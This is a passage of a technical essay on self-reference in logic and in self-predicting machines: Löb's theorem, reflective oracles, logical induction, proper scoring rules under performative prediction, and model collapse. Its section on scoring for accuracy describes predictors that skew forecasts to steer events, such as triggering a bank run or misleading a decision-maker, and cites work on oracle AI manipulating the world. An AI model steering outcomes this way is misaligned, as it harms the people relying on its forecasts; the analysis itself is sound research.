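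If Billon is right, some popular treatments of the liar don't help with the truth-teller. Adding a third value, "neither", gives the liar an acceptable value, but the truth-teller already had two and now has three. Billon suggests that one might instead accept that the definition picks out several sentences that look the same but differ in truth value. He also notes that revision theory blocks his argument, because it lets a reasoner replace a circular term with its definition only while keeping track of the step at which the replacement happens.

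His argument depends on whether understanding a sentence guarantees that it has exactly one truth value. Someone who thinks that understanding a sentence means knowing what would make it true can deny this, since everyone knows what would make the truth-teller true, and that doesn't settle whether it is true. The equation c = c is still a good model for a self-predicting machine. The instruction "Print whichever word you will print" is clear, but more than one behavior satisfies it, and the machine still has to print something.

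### "This sentence is provable"

Replacing "true" with "provable" in the truth-teller removes the choice of truth value. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a formula of arithmetic that expresses its own provability is provable or left open by the axioms. Like the truth-teller, the formula seems to allow either answer. If it is provable, it is true, and if it is not provable, it is false, with no obvious contradiction in either case.

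Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on how one expresses provability. In *The Henkin Sentence*, Halbach and Visser explain a simplified version of his example that Henkin suggested. Let K be the sentence "K is provable and different from K." The system can refute K, since nothing is different from itself. But "provable and different from K" applies to exactly the provable sentences, because K isn't one of them. So K in a sense expresses its own provability, and yet it is refutable. Henkin objected that being provable and being provable-and-different-from-K are different properties, even if they apply to the same sentences.

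Martin Löb then proved that for any normal way of expressing provability, all of Henkin's sentences are provable. This follows from his more general theorem that if the system proves □A → A, where □A means "A is provable", then it proves A. Each Henkin sentence H is provably equivalent to □H, so the system proves □H → H, and therefore H.

*What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) and *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) prove the theorem with a helper sentence L, equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". The proof uses three ordinary facts about provability: the system can prove that its theorems are provable, it can chain proofs, and it can prove that whatever is provable is provably provable.

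1. L implies □L → A. Since the system can prove this and chain proofs together, □L implies □□L → □A.
2. But □L also implies □□L, so □L implies □A.
3. By assumption □A implies A, so □L implies A.
4. Step 3 is just what L amounts to, so the system has proved L.
5. Since it has proved L, it can prove □L, and by step 3 it can prove A.

The same argument doesn't work for truth. Everyone accepts that, for any sentence A, if A is true then A. If we replaced provability with truth, the five steps would therefore prove every sentence, including "snow is black". Provability doesn't have this problem because, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains, a consistent system can prove □A → A only for sentences A that it can prove anyway.

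A proof is also a finite string of symbols that anyone can check, and whether one exists doesn't depend on what people choose to call H, so H has only one possible status. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns that the provability of such a sentence doesn't by itself imply that it is true, but H is true if the system proves only truths.

Arithmetic can also express truth for limited classes of sentences, so a truth-teller can be written as a formula. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) point out in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that every sentence in such a class, including 0 = 0 and 0 = 1, is equivalent to the statement of its own truth. We therefore can't learn anything about a particular truth-teller from that equivalence alone. Halbach and Visser note that for the simplest of these classes, the truth-teller may be provable, refutable or neither,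 depending on how the logician codes sentences as numbers and constructs the self-reference. These details seem to have nothing to do with the sentence's meaning, but they can settle whether it is true, which nothing does for the truth-teller in English.

### A program that proves its own answer

Löb's theorem has a consequence for programs that try to work out their own output. Suppose a programmer writes a program that contains its own text and follows two instructions:

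1. Search through all the proofs in a standard formal system for a proof that this program prints "red". If you find one, print "red" and stop.
2. If that search ends without success, do the same for "blue".

There are infinitely many proofs to check, so if the first search finds nothing, it never ends and the second instruction never runs. The program therefore prints "red" exactly when there is a proof that it prints "red". The system can prove this equivalence from the program's text, which makes "this program prints 'red'" a Henkin sentence. By Löb's theorem, that sentence has a proof. The first search finds it, and the program prints "red".

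If the programmer swaps the two colors, the same argument shows that the program prints "blue". Each program correctly predicts its own output and has a proof that the prediction is correct, but neither proof gives a reason to prefer its color. The order of the search determines the color, just as the default did in the program that randomly stopped simulating itself.

A program that ran a copy of itself to see what it would print never printed anything, because each copy had to run another copy. The proof-searching program avoids this regress because a proof can establish what a computation outputs without running it. Proof search can therefore answer a question that self-simulation would never answer.

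Löb's theorem doesn't apply as directly if the program searches a single list of proofs for both colors and prints the first answer it finds. A proof that the program prints "red" then no longer guarantees that it will, because a proof that it prints "blue" might come earlier. Which proof appears first, if either does, depends on the list. A similar notion in logic is Rosser provability, under which a sentence counts as provable only if no proof of its negation comes before its own. Grabmayr and colleagues give Rosser provability as an example of a fairly natural notion for which self-referential sentences needn't all have the same status.

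### Comparing sentences with predictors

Each kind of sentence has a close counterpart among machines that forecast their own output.

| Sentence | Machine | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" is true | Forecasts how often other runs print "red" | One |
| Ann's statement about Ben and Cal | Publishes a forecast with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | One, despite the circle |
| Truth-teller | Names the word it is printing | All |
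| Liar | Names the word that a contrary device will print | None |

Kripke's point about Jones and Nixon also applies to predictors. The question "Which word will the machine in room 12 print at noon?" is an ordinary forecasting problem for every machine except the one in room 12, whose answer may itself be the word it prints at noon. A filter based only on the wording of questions would not detect this difference.

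The comparison is also inexact because a logician can leave the truth-teller without a truth value, while a language model has to give every possible next token a probability. A probability of 0.5 for "red" is still a forecast, and it is exactly as correct as 0.1 or 0.9, because the program will then draw "red" half the time.

Letting the machine decline to answer doesn't help much. If someone asks whether it will print "yes" or "no" and it prints "neither", the reply is correct because it printed neither word. The machine now has three correct answers instead of two, much as Billon's third truth value gave the truth-teller one more option.

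A machine allowed a longer reply could print "Either word would be correct," which is grounded because it follows from how the machine works. Kripke's learner can't make the corresponding remark about the truth-teller, because denying that it is true amounts to calling it false. Kripke concedes that anyone describing such gaps must step outside the language whose truths they are describing, and writes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." Nothing similar stops a machine from reporting its own situation, but if the format allows only "yes" or "no", it must still print one of them.

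Forecasts also come in degrees. If truth came in degrees, the liar would stop being a problem, because a sentence whose value is one minus itself can have the value 0.5, just as a forecast of 0.5 was correct when f(p) = 1 − p. The truth-teller would be worse off, with every value from 0 to 1 acceptable where there had been two. (A reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities needs a good deal more machinery than this.)

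Because forecasts allow degrees, a small outside influence also affects them differently from the truth-teller. "Snow is black or this sentence is true" is as open as the truth-teller alone, while replacing "Snow is black" with a true sentence makes the whole sentence true. Forecasts allow a case in between. As the example of 99% compliance showed, even a weak outside influence leaves only one correct forecast, but an observer will struggle to tell it from the wrong ones. Exact self-prediction is therefore more fragile than ungroundedness.

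The largest difference is that a machine's output has a physical cause, whereas nothing makes the truth-teller true, if it is true. When a machine prints "red", the cause is its program, stored numbers, input and perhaps a random draw. An engineer with a copy of all of these can run the copy and learn the output beforehand, so the output is not an unknowable truth of the kind Sorensen describes.

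In Kripke's construction, two truth-tellers can each be true, false or blank independently of the other, which gives nine combinations, and no fact about the sentences forces them to agree. Two computers that run the same program on the same input with the same random numbers, however, will print the same word. Revision theory fits the machines better than Kripke's blank start does, because a machine always begins in some state, and that state can serve as revision theory's starting guess.

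So the truth-teller shows only that requiring a self-predicting machine's answer to be correct doesn't determine what the machine prints. Something else can still determine it. If a stray setting makes the machine print "red", for example, an engineer can find the setting and reverse it. The machine will then print "blue" and be just as accurate.

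## Formal models of a reasoner that asks about itself

A reasoner with beliefs about its own outputs seems to face the same problem that SPITE creates for PREDICT. Since 2013, several mathematical systems have avoided this problem by letting the reasoner be uncertain about itself. They all assign the liar a single probability, usually 1/2, but they allow several probabilities for the truth-teller and include no rule for choosing one.

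### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer in general. A program can call it and receive a 0 or a 1. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle.

A query O(M, p) names a program M and a threshold p, and means "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

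- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random with any odds.

The counterpart of SPITE is the program M := 1 − O(M, 1/2), which queries the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability x, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, so M would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, so M would always output 1. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with x = 1/2, which is possible because the last rule lets it randomize in that case.

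The counterpart of the truth-teller is M := O(M, 1/2), which outputs the oracle's answer unchanged. M now outputs 1 with probability x.

| Chance x that the oracle answers 1 | Chance that M outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always 0 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | always 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either, at any odds | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | always 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | always 1 | yes |

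Every other value between 0 and 1/2 fails for the same reason as 0.3, and every other value between 1/2 and 1 fails for the same reason as 0.7. The program therefore has exactly three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1.

There are only three solutions because M uses a single threshold. Suppose M instead picks one of the 100 thresholds 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99 at random and outputs the oracle's answer for that threshold. Then 0.37 is a solution. The oracle answers 1 for the 37 thresholds below 0.37 and 0 for those above it, and it can answer 0 for 0.37, so M outputs 1 in 37 cases out of 100. The same reasoning works for every multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1, so there are 101 solutions.

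A program can also find a probability to any precision by binary search, halving the possible range with each query, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If a program searches for the probability that it will itself output 1, and then outputs 1 with the probability it finds, its self-prediction is unconstrained, because every number from 0 to 1 is a solution.

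The oracle has similar freedom with programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 in 30% of runs, outputs 0 in 50%, and runs forever in the other 20%. The oracle can divide the remaining 20% between the two outputs in any proportion, so it can treat the probability of 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. For the program that endlessly simulates itself, it can use any number from 0 to 1. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the oracle can even assign different numbers to two programs that behave identically.

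### Why the existence proof gives no rule for choosing

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow the rules for every program at once, even though changing one answer can change what many other programs output. In their proof, they describe a candidate oracle with two infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1.

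They then define how to revise the tables. The new answer to a query is 1 if the program's listed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. To revise a program's probability, they follow one step of its computation. If that step is a coin toss, for example, they average the probabilities listed for the two ways the program could continue. A reflective oracle is a pair of tables that these rules can leave unchanged.

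Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover this case because the revised answer jumps at the threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional extension of Kakutani's theorem, which allows a revision to produce a set of values rather than a single value.

A graph shows how this works for a single program. The horizontal axis is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the vertical axis is the probability that it would output 1 if the oracle answered based on that probability. For the liar program, the graph runs along the top of the square, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom, so it crosses the diagonal once, at 1/2. For M := O(M, 1/2), it runs along the bottom, rises vertically at 1/2 and continues along the top, so it meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1. The theorem guarantees only that the graph meets the diagonal at least once.

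Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that one can fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find an oracle that follows the rules for all the others. One can therefore fix the answer to O(M, 1/2) at 0, 1 or a fair coin toss. Each choice is consistent for M, so each belongs to some fully reflective oracle. Two truth-teller programs with slightly different texts can get opposite answers, much as two truth-teller sentences could in Kripke's construction.

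This proof doesn't show how to build an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure that approaches one in the limit. The procedure lists all possible queries and builds a partial oracle in stages. At stage k, the partial oracle answers the first k queries to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Each extension must pass a finite consistency check, and the procedure backtracks if none does. The answers eventually settle, but an observer can't be sure when they have.

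When several extensions pass, the instruction is just "Pick one". If O(M, 1/2) comes first in the list, a search that tries low values first will settle on 0, and one that tries high values first will settle on 1. A method that adjusts an oracle in small steps can end at a solution that scores worse than another. The decision theory FixDT would choose the fixed point with the best consequences, but the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't rank outcomes.

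### Sentences about their own probability

Other systems assign probabilities to sentences instead of programs. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language can't define its own truth. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where they did the work.)

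*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* uses a language with a symbol for the reasoner's own probabilities. The reasoner knows these to any precision, but not exactly. If its probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies strictly between a and b. This rule can't be extended to cases where the actual probability equals a or b, as it is in a version quoted in a comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Under that version, if the reasoner's probability were exactly 0.5 and a and b were both 0.5, it would have to be certain that the probability lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.5, which is impossible.

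The sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1/2" resembles the liar paradox. If the reasoner gave it probability 0.4, it would be certain that the probability was below 1/2, so it would have to give the sentence probability 1. If it gave the sentence probability 0.6, it would be certain that the sentence was false, so it would have to give it probability 0. The only consistent probability is 1/2. In that case, the reasoner knows that its probability is extremely close to 1/2 but is unsure whether it is below.

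If "below" becomes "above", the sentence is a truth-teller. A probability of 0.6 would make the reasoner certain that the sentence was true, and 0.4 would make it certain that the sentence was false, so neither is stable. The values 0, 1/2 and 1 all satisfy the principle. Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist, so their proof doesn't determine which of these values to assign either.

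qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, set out to analyze such truth-tellers by proving a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, which had settled the case of "this sentence is provable". A probabilistic version that forced the truth-teller's probability to be 1 would need some further assumption, because a reasoner who is certain that the sentence is false also satisfies the principle. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes another approach, extending Kripke's construction to probabilities and using the word "true" to state what a reasoner knows about its own.

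### Prices for sentences about prices

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that a computer could run, although far too slowly to be useful. The reasoner works like a market. Each day it sets a price for a share in each sentence, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so the price serves as a probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit these prices, which roughly means that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

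Take the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents." If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market. The rules therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a balancing price exists. With one such sentence for each day, the prices approach 50 cents. If they stayed at 40 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader could keep paying 40 cents for shares that paid out $1.

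With "above" in place of "below", a price that stayed at 70 cents would make the sentences true and earn buyers 30 cents a share, so it would have to rise towards $1. A price that stayed at 30 cents would make the sentences false and earn sellers 30 cents a share, so it would have to fall towards zero. Near $1 or zero, the price is almost exactly right, so traders can gain almost nothing. The requirement even allows a price near $1 on odd-numbered days and near zero on even-numbered ones. The price on a given day depends on how the algorithm searches for a balancing price.

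### Games and agents that predict themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues developed reflective oracles to model players who reason about each other. Each player calls the oracle to find out which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. The players always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game results from some reflective oracle.

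Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. Each should keep right if the other is more likely than not to do so. There are three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin. These correspond to the three solutions of M := O(M, 1/2), except that the loop runs through two programs rather than one. Choosing an oracle therefore includes game theory's old problem of explaining which equilibrium people reach.

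The drivers also have to use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle favored left and the other's favored right, each would predict the other wrongly. Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle, although they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. They find the assumption more sensible when a single agent uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

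Wyeth and colleagues' main result concerns players who have to learn each other's strategies. They can learn to predict one another if each initially gives some probability to what the others actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its predictions of the others. Using a shared reflective oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who reason about the whole class. They also construct an agent that forecasts its own later actions instead of planning them, and uses that forecast to choose its current action.

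None of this determines which oracle the players share. All reflective oracles agree about ordinary programs that always finish and never call an oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open what else they must agree on. Some of this freedom in choosing an oracle is useful to the theory. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player will choose at random only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle's arbitrary treatment of programs that never finish can make those payoffs exactly equal.

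Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, tried to remove that arbitrariness. In the standard theory, an agent and its environment are separate programs that exchange messages. In their version, one program produces a record of the agent's actions and observations, and the agent forecasts all of it, including its own actions.

One design replaces the reflective oracle with one that answers questions about the agent's own forecast. The forecast is a weighted average over all programs of a certain kind, typically with more weight on simpler ones. These programs may call the oracle too. A program that stops producing output adds nothing to the forecast from then on. The drawback is that all the agents must use the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

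Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for any suitable weights, but they don't know whether it is unique. A simplified example suggests it may not be. Suppose 90% of the weight goes to a program that prints 1 if the agent gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and prints 0 otherwise. If the oracle reports that the probability is above 1/2, the program prints 1, so the probability is at least 0.9. If the oracle reports that it is below 1/2, the program prints 0, so the probability is at most 0.1. Either report would be correct, whatever the other programs print. If the program had only 1% of the weight, the other programs would usually determine which side of 1/2 the probability falls on, and only one report would be correct.

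Experience wouldn't show the agent that it had the wrong oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth in any world that one of these programs describes. But the programs can call the oracle, so its answers help determine what happens in that world. If the program in the 90% example were the true one, an agent would mostly see whichever of 0 and 1 its oracle favored.

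## What scoring for accuracy favours when every answer is accurate

A reflective oracle may give 0, 1/2 or 1 as its answer about the truth-teller program, all equally acceptable, but 0 and 1 have a higher expected logarithmic score than 1/2. A predictor that knows how each forecast would affect the outcome can pick the one with the highest expected score, taking those effects into account. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a choice performatively optimal. When every forecast is correct, the performatively optimal ones are those that leave no uncertainty about the outcome.

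### Why certainty scores best

The expected logarithmic score is −H(q) − D(q, p), where H is the entropy and D the divergence. In unconstrained self-prediction q always equals p, so the divergence is zero whatever the machine forecasts, and only the entropy is left:

E(p) = −H(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this function is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative below 0.5 and positive above it, so the score is lowest at 0.5, where it is −0.69. It is −0.61 at 0.7, −0.33 at 0.9 and −0.06 at 0.99, and it reaches 0 at certainty. All of these forecasts are accurate, so the machine that gives "red" a probability of 0.5 scores worst only because a 50–50 outcome is the hardest to predict.

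Under the logarithmic score, an even spread over n possible words scores −ln n, while certainty about any one of them scores 0, so n forecasts tie for the best score. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an even spread scores −10.8 per token. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a model that is certain of every token scores a perfect 0 whatever it writes. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The logarithmic score rewards certainty about a single passage but does not favour sensible passages over gibberish.

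### The general form

Other proper scoring rules also reward certainty here. Gneiting and Raftery showed that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function G, with the expected score

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. Strictly convex means that the graph of G curves upward everywhere, like the cross-section of a bowl. By reporting p, a forecaster chooses the straight line that touches the bowl at p, and the expected score is the height of that line at the true probability q. The line lies below the bowl everywhere except at the point of contact. If q is fixed, the forecaster therefore does best with the line that touches the bowl at q, which means reporting q.

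When every forecast is correct, q always equals p, so the expected score is G(p). Because G is bowl-shaped, it is highest at 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use this case, f(p) = p, in one of their proofs, noting that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores less than some other forecast. They also prove that if only some forecasts are fixed points, the best-scoring fixed points are always among the most extreme, which with two outcomes means the lowest or the highest.

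A correct forecast of 100% needn't earn the same score as a correct forecast of 0%. The two scores are equal under the logarithmic and Brier rules, which treat the two outcomes alike. But *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that Oesterheld and colleagues developed into their paper, gives the example G(p) = p², under which a forecaster earns 2p − p² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. This is the Brier score (counted as minus the squared error) plus one point whenever the event happens.

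A weather forecaster can't make it rain, so the bonus doesn't affect which forecast is best, and the rule is strictly proper. A machine that predicts its own output can get the bonus by making the event happen. If the event is printing "red", certainty about "red" scores 1 and certainty about "blue" scores 0, although both forecasts are perfect. A developer who tested the rule only on weather forecasts would find the same best forecasts as under the Brier score, and could easily miss that the rule favors one word when a machine predicts itself.

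### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

So far the best-scoring forecasts have at least been correct. They often aren't when a forecast has only partial influence. In the concert example, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the only correct forecast is 0.5. The newspaper's expected score is

E(p) = (0.2 + 0.6p) ln p + (0.8 − 0.6p) ln(1 − p).

| Forecast p | True probability | Entropy | Divergence | Expected score |
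|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.664 | 0.015 | −0.679 |
| 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.610 | 0.055 | −0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.539 | 0.189 | −0.729 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.500 | infinite | minus infinity |

The score peaks at about 0.835, where the true chance of a sell-out is only 0.70. Compared with the correct forecast, the exaggeration costs 0.055 in divergence, but it makes the outcome more predictable and so saves 0.083 in entropy. The slope of the score shows the same balance:

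(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln(p/(1 − p)).

The first term is the penalty for moving further from the truth, and the second is the gain from making the outcome less uncertain. At a forecast of 0.835, they are −0.973 and +0.973, so they cancel. By symmetry, a forecast of 0.165 scores just as well, with a true chance of 0.30. Under the Brier score, the newspaper would do best by announcing that the concert was certain to sell out, or certain not to, though either forecast would be wrong by 20 percentage points. The logarithmic score prevents this only because its penalty for mistaken certainty is infinite.

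*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the result through betting. Suppose a trader buys shares that pay $1 if the concert sells out, and keeps buying until the price reaches the trader's honest estimate of 50 cents. The trader now owns many shares. If buying a few more at 51 cents makes a sell-out more likely, the gain on the shares already owned can outweigh the small loss on the new ones, so the trader keeps buying past 50 cents. Maximizing a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market.

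A correct forecast is rarely the best-scoring one in such cases. At a fixed point, f(p) = p, so the first term of the slope is zero. The whole slope is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome or p is exactly 0.5. Otherwise the predictor can improve its score by making its forecast slightly inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version: if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is performatively optimal. This result does not cover the best forecasts in unconstrained self-prediction, which are exactly 0 and 1.

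The errors can be considerable. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random response functions with five possible outcomes and found the highest-scoring forecast under a quadratic score for 948 of them. On average, these forecasts were a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point. These were toy problems, so they don't show how large the errors would be in a real forecasting system.

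The gap between the highest-scoring forecast and the correct one can grow as self-prediction becomes nearly unconstrained. In the earlier example of 99% compliance, the only correct forecast, 0.3, scores −0.61, while a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.34. The highest-scoring forecast is about 0.0004, which makes the true probability about 0.0034 and scores −0.03. A predictor that maximizes its score therefore wouldn't give the correct forecast.

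Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But such a rule can make the stakes extremely uneven. A human forecaster might face stakes of millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Even when a rule does keep errors small, it still gives the predictor an incentive to choose one fixed point over another.

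### How predictability brings in the rest of the world

The exact tie between "red" and "blue" depends on both words being perfectly predictable once the machine has settled on them. If a faulty screen garbled "blue" slightly more often than "red", a predictor of what appears on the screen would score better by making "red" appear, even though the fault has nothing to do with which word is more useful or appropriate. When forecasts affect larger events, facts about people can break the tie.

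In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the correct forecasts of a run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The logarithmic score is −0.67 for 0.6 and −0.33 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so among correct forecasts it doesn't favor a probable run over an improbable one. But a predictor that maximizes its score isn't limited to correct forecasts, and depositors don't respond symmetrically. A forecast of 0 still leaves an 8.1% chance of a run, while a forecast of 1 leaves only a 5.4% chance of no run, so a run is the easier outcome to make predictable. The highest-scoring forecast is about 0.97, which makes the true chance about 0.94 and scores −0.25. The best low forecast, about 0.055, scores −0.30.

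A newspaper that printed the highest-scoring forecast would therefore probably cause a bank run, even though a forecast of 10% would also be perfectly accurate. The scoring rule contains no term for the bank or its depositors. The run would result from a small difference in how reliably depositors respond to high and low forecasts.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well: learning, which fits forecasts to the world as it is, and steering, which moves the world to a state that is easier to forecast. Conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each possible decision, don't remove the reward for steering. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, drivers take the more predictable Route B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was wrong.

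In their numerical example, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest about both, the decision-maker takes the first option and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first option a 0.2 chance and leaves the second at 0.25, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score improves to about −0.19. The forecast for the chosen option is accurate, but the decision-maker's chance of success has halved.

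Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people reject forecasts that lead to bad outcomes, the predicted future only has to look good to the people reading the forecast, so scoring for accuracy rewards the predictor for finding predictable futures that seem good. They add that a forecast everyone dislikes can still come true when acting on it is rational for each person separately. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if the resulting forecast isn't a fixed point.

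Since the trouble comes from the entropy term, one remedy is to leave it out. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast by an estimate of its divergence alone, which requires observing several outcomes under the same forecast. In the concert example, the newspaper would then do best by printing 0.5. In unconstrained self-prediction, however, every forecast has zero divergence, so the rule removes the reward for certainty and leaves all the forecasts tied. (*Joint Scoring Rules* instead removes the incentive to influence decisions by making several predictors compete.)

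### A predictor that doesn't use its influence

These results describe a predictor that compares forecasts by the scores they would earn after changing the outcome, but a predictor can be accurate without making that comparison. If the newspaper starts at 0.835 and repeatedly corrects its forecast to match the observed frequency of sell-outs, it approaches 0.5, as before. Its expected score gets worse with each correction, from −0.665 towards −0.693, because the concert becomes harder to predict as the forecast becomes better calibrated.

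Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the end point of such a process performatively stable, meaning that no other forecast would have scored better against the outcomes that this one produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are the fixed points. In unconstrained self-prediction there are no errors to correct, so the predictor moves towards certainty only if it also tries to improve its score by influencing the outcome. Training a system to predict accurately need not produce a predictor that does this.

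## What training on a model's own outputs selects

A predictor that compares forecasts by their expected scores will favor certainty when every forecast is correct. Ordinary training instead adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that it assigns more probability to the outcomes that occurred, without comparing the scores of different forecasts. The model's eventual answer depends on the combined effect of these adjustments, and may not be the one with the best expected score.

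### Why the average adjustment is zero

Suppose a model prints "red" with probability p, and its developers then train it on the words it printed, using the logarithmic score. If the word was "red", the score is ln p, which has slope 1/p, so training raises p. If the word was "blue", the score is ln(1 − p), which has slope −1/(1 − p), so training lowers p. The model prints "red" with probability p, so the average slope is

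p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 1 − 1 = 0.

At p = 0.7, for example, "red" comes up 70% of the time and pushes p up with a force of 1.43, while "blue" comes up 30% of the time and pushes p down with a force of 3.33. On average the pushes cancel exactly, as they do for every p between 0 and 1.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the expected score −H(p) has slope ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 at p = 0.7. The 0.85 measures how the score changes if p rises and the model therefore prints "red" more often. Training computes its slope after the model has printed the word, when changing p can no longer affect which word it was.

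### Drift and model collapse

Training can still change the model when the average is zero, because any real batch of words contains slightly too many or too few of each. Suppose the model prints 100 words and its developers set p, the probability of "red", to the share of "red" among them. If 73 are "red", p becomes 0.73, and the model uses that probability for the next 100 words.

The new value p′ equals p on average, so no round favors either word. But the variance of a single word, p(1 − p), tends to shrink. Since p′ has variance p(1 − p)/100,

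average of p′(1 − p′) = p − p² − p(1 − p)/100 = 0.99 p(1 − p).

The expected variance therefore falls by 1% a round, so half of it is gone after 69 rounds and 99% after about 460. Eventually a round contains only one of the words, and the model never prints the other again.

Chance decides which word survives, weighted by the model's starting probabilities. The average of p never changes and p must end at 0 or 1, so a model that starts at 0.7 ends at "red" with probability 0.7. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) proves the same for a model that gives every possible output its own probability, and describes the process as amplifying biases that were already in the data. The model ends with a perfect score because it is certain of the surviving word, but the better score played no part in moving p towards certainty.

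Rare answers usually disappear first. A word with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a round of 100 samples, and if it is absent, its probability drops to zero permanently. Researchers call this loss of variety "model collapse." *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages that Shumailov and colleagues distinguished in 2024: early collapse, when a model loses the rare outputs, and late collapse, when its outputs no longer reflect the variety of the original data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts that a bell curve also shrinks to zero width if a program repeatedly draws numbers from it and fits a new curve to them.

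Larger samples only slow the process. With 10,000 words a round instead of 100, the expected variance would fall by 0.01% each round. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds the same proportional delay in a model of random counts.

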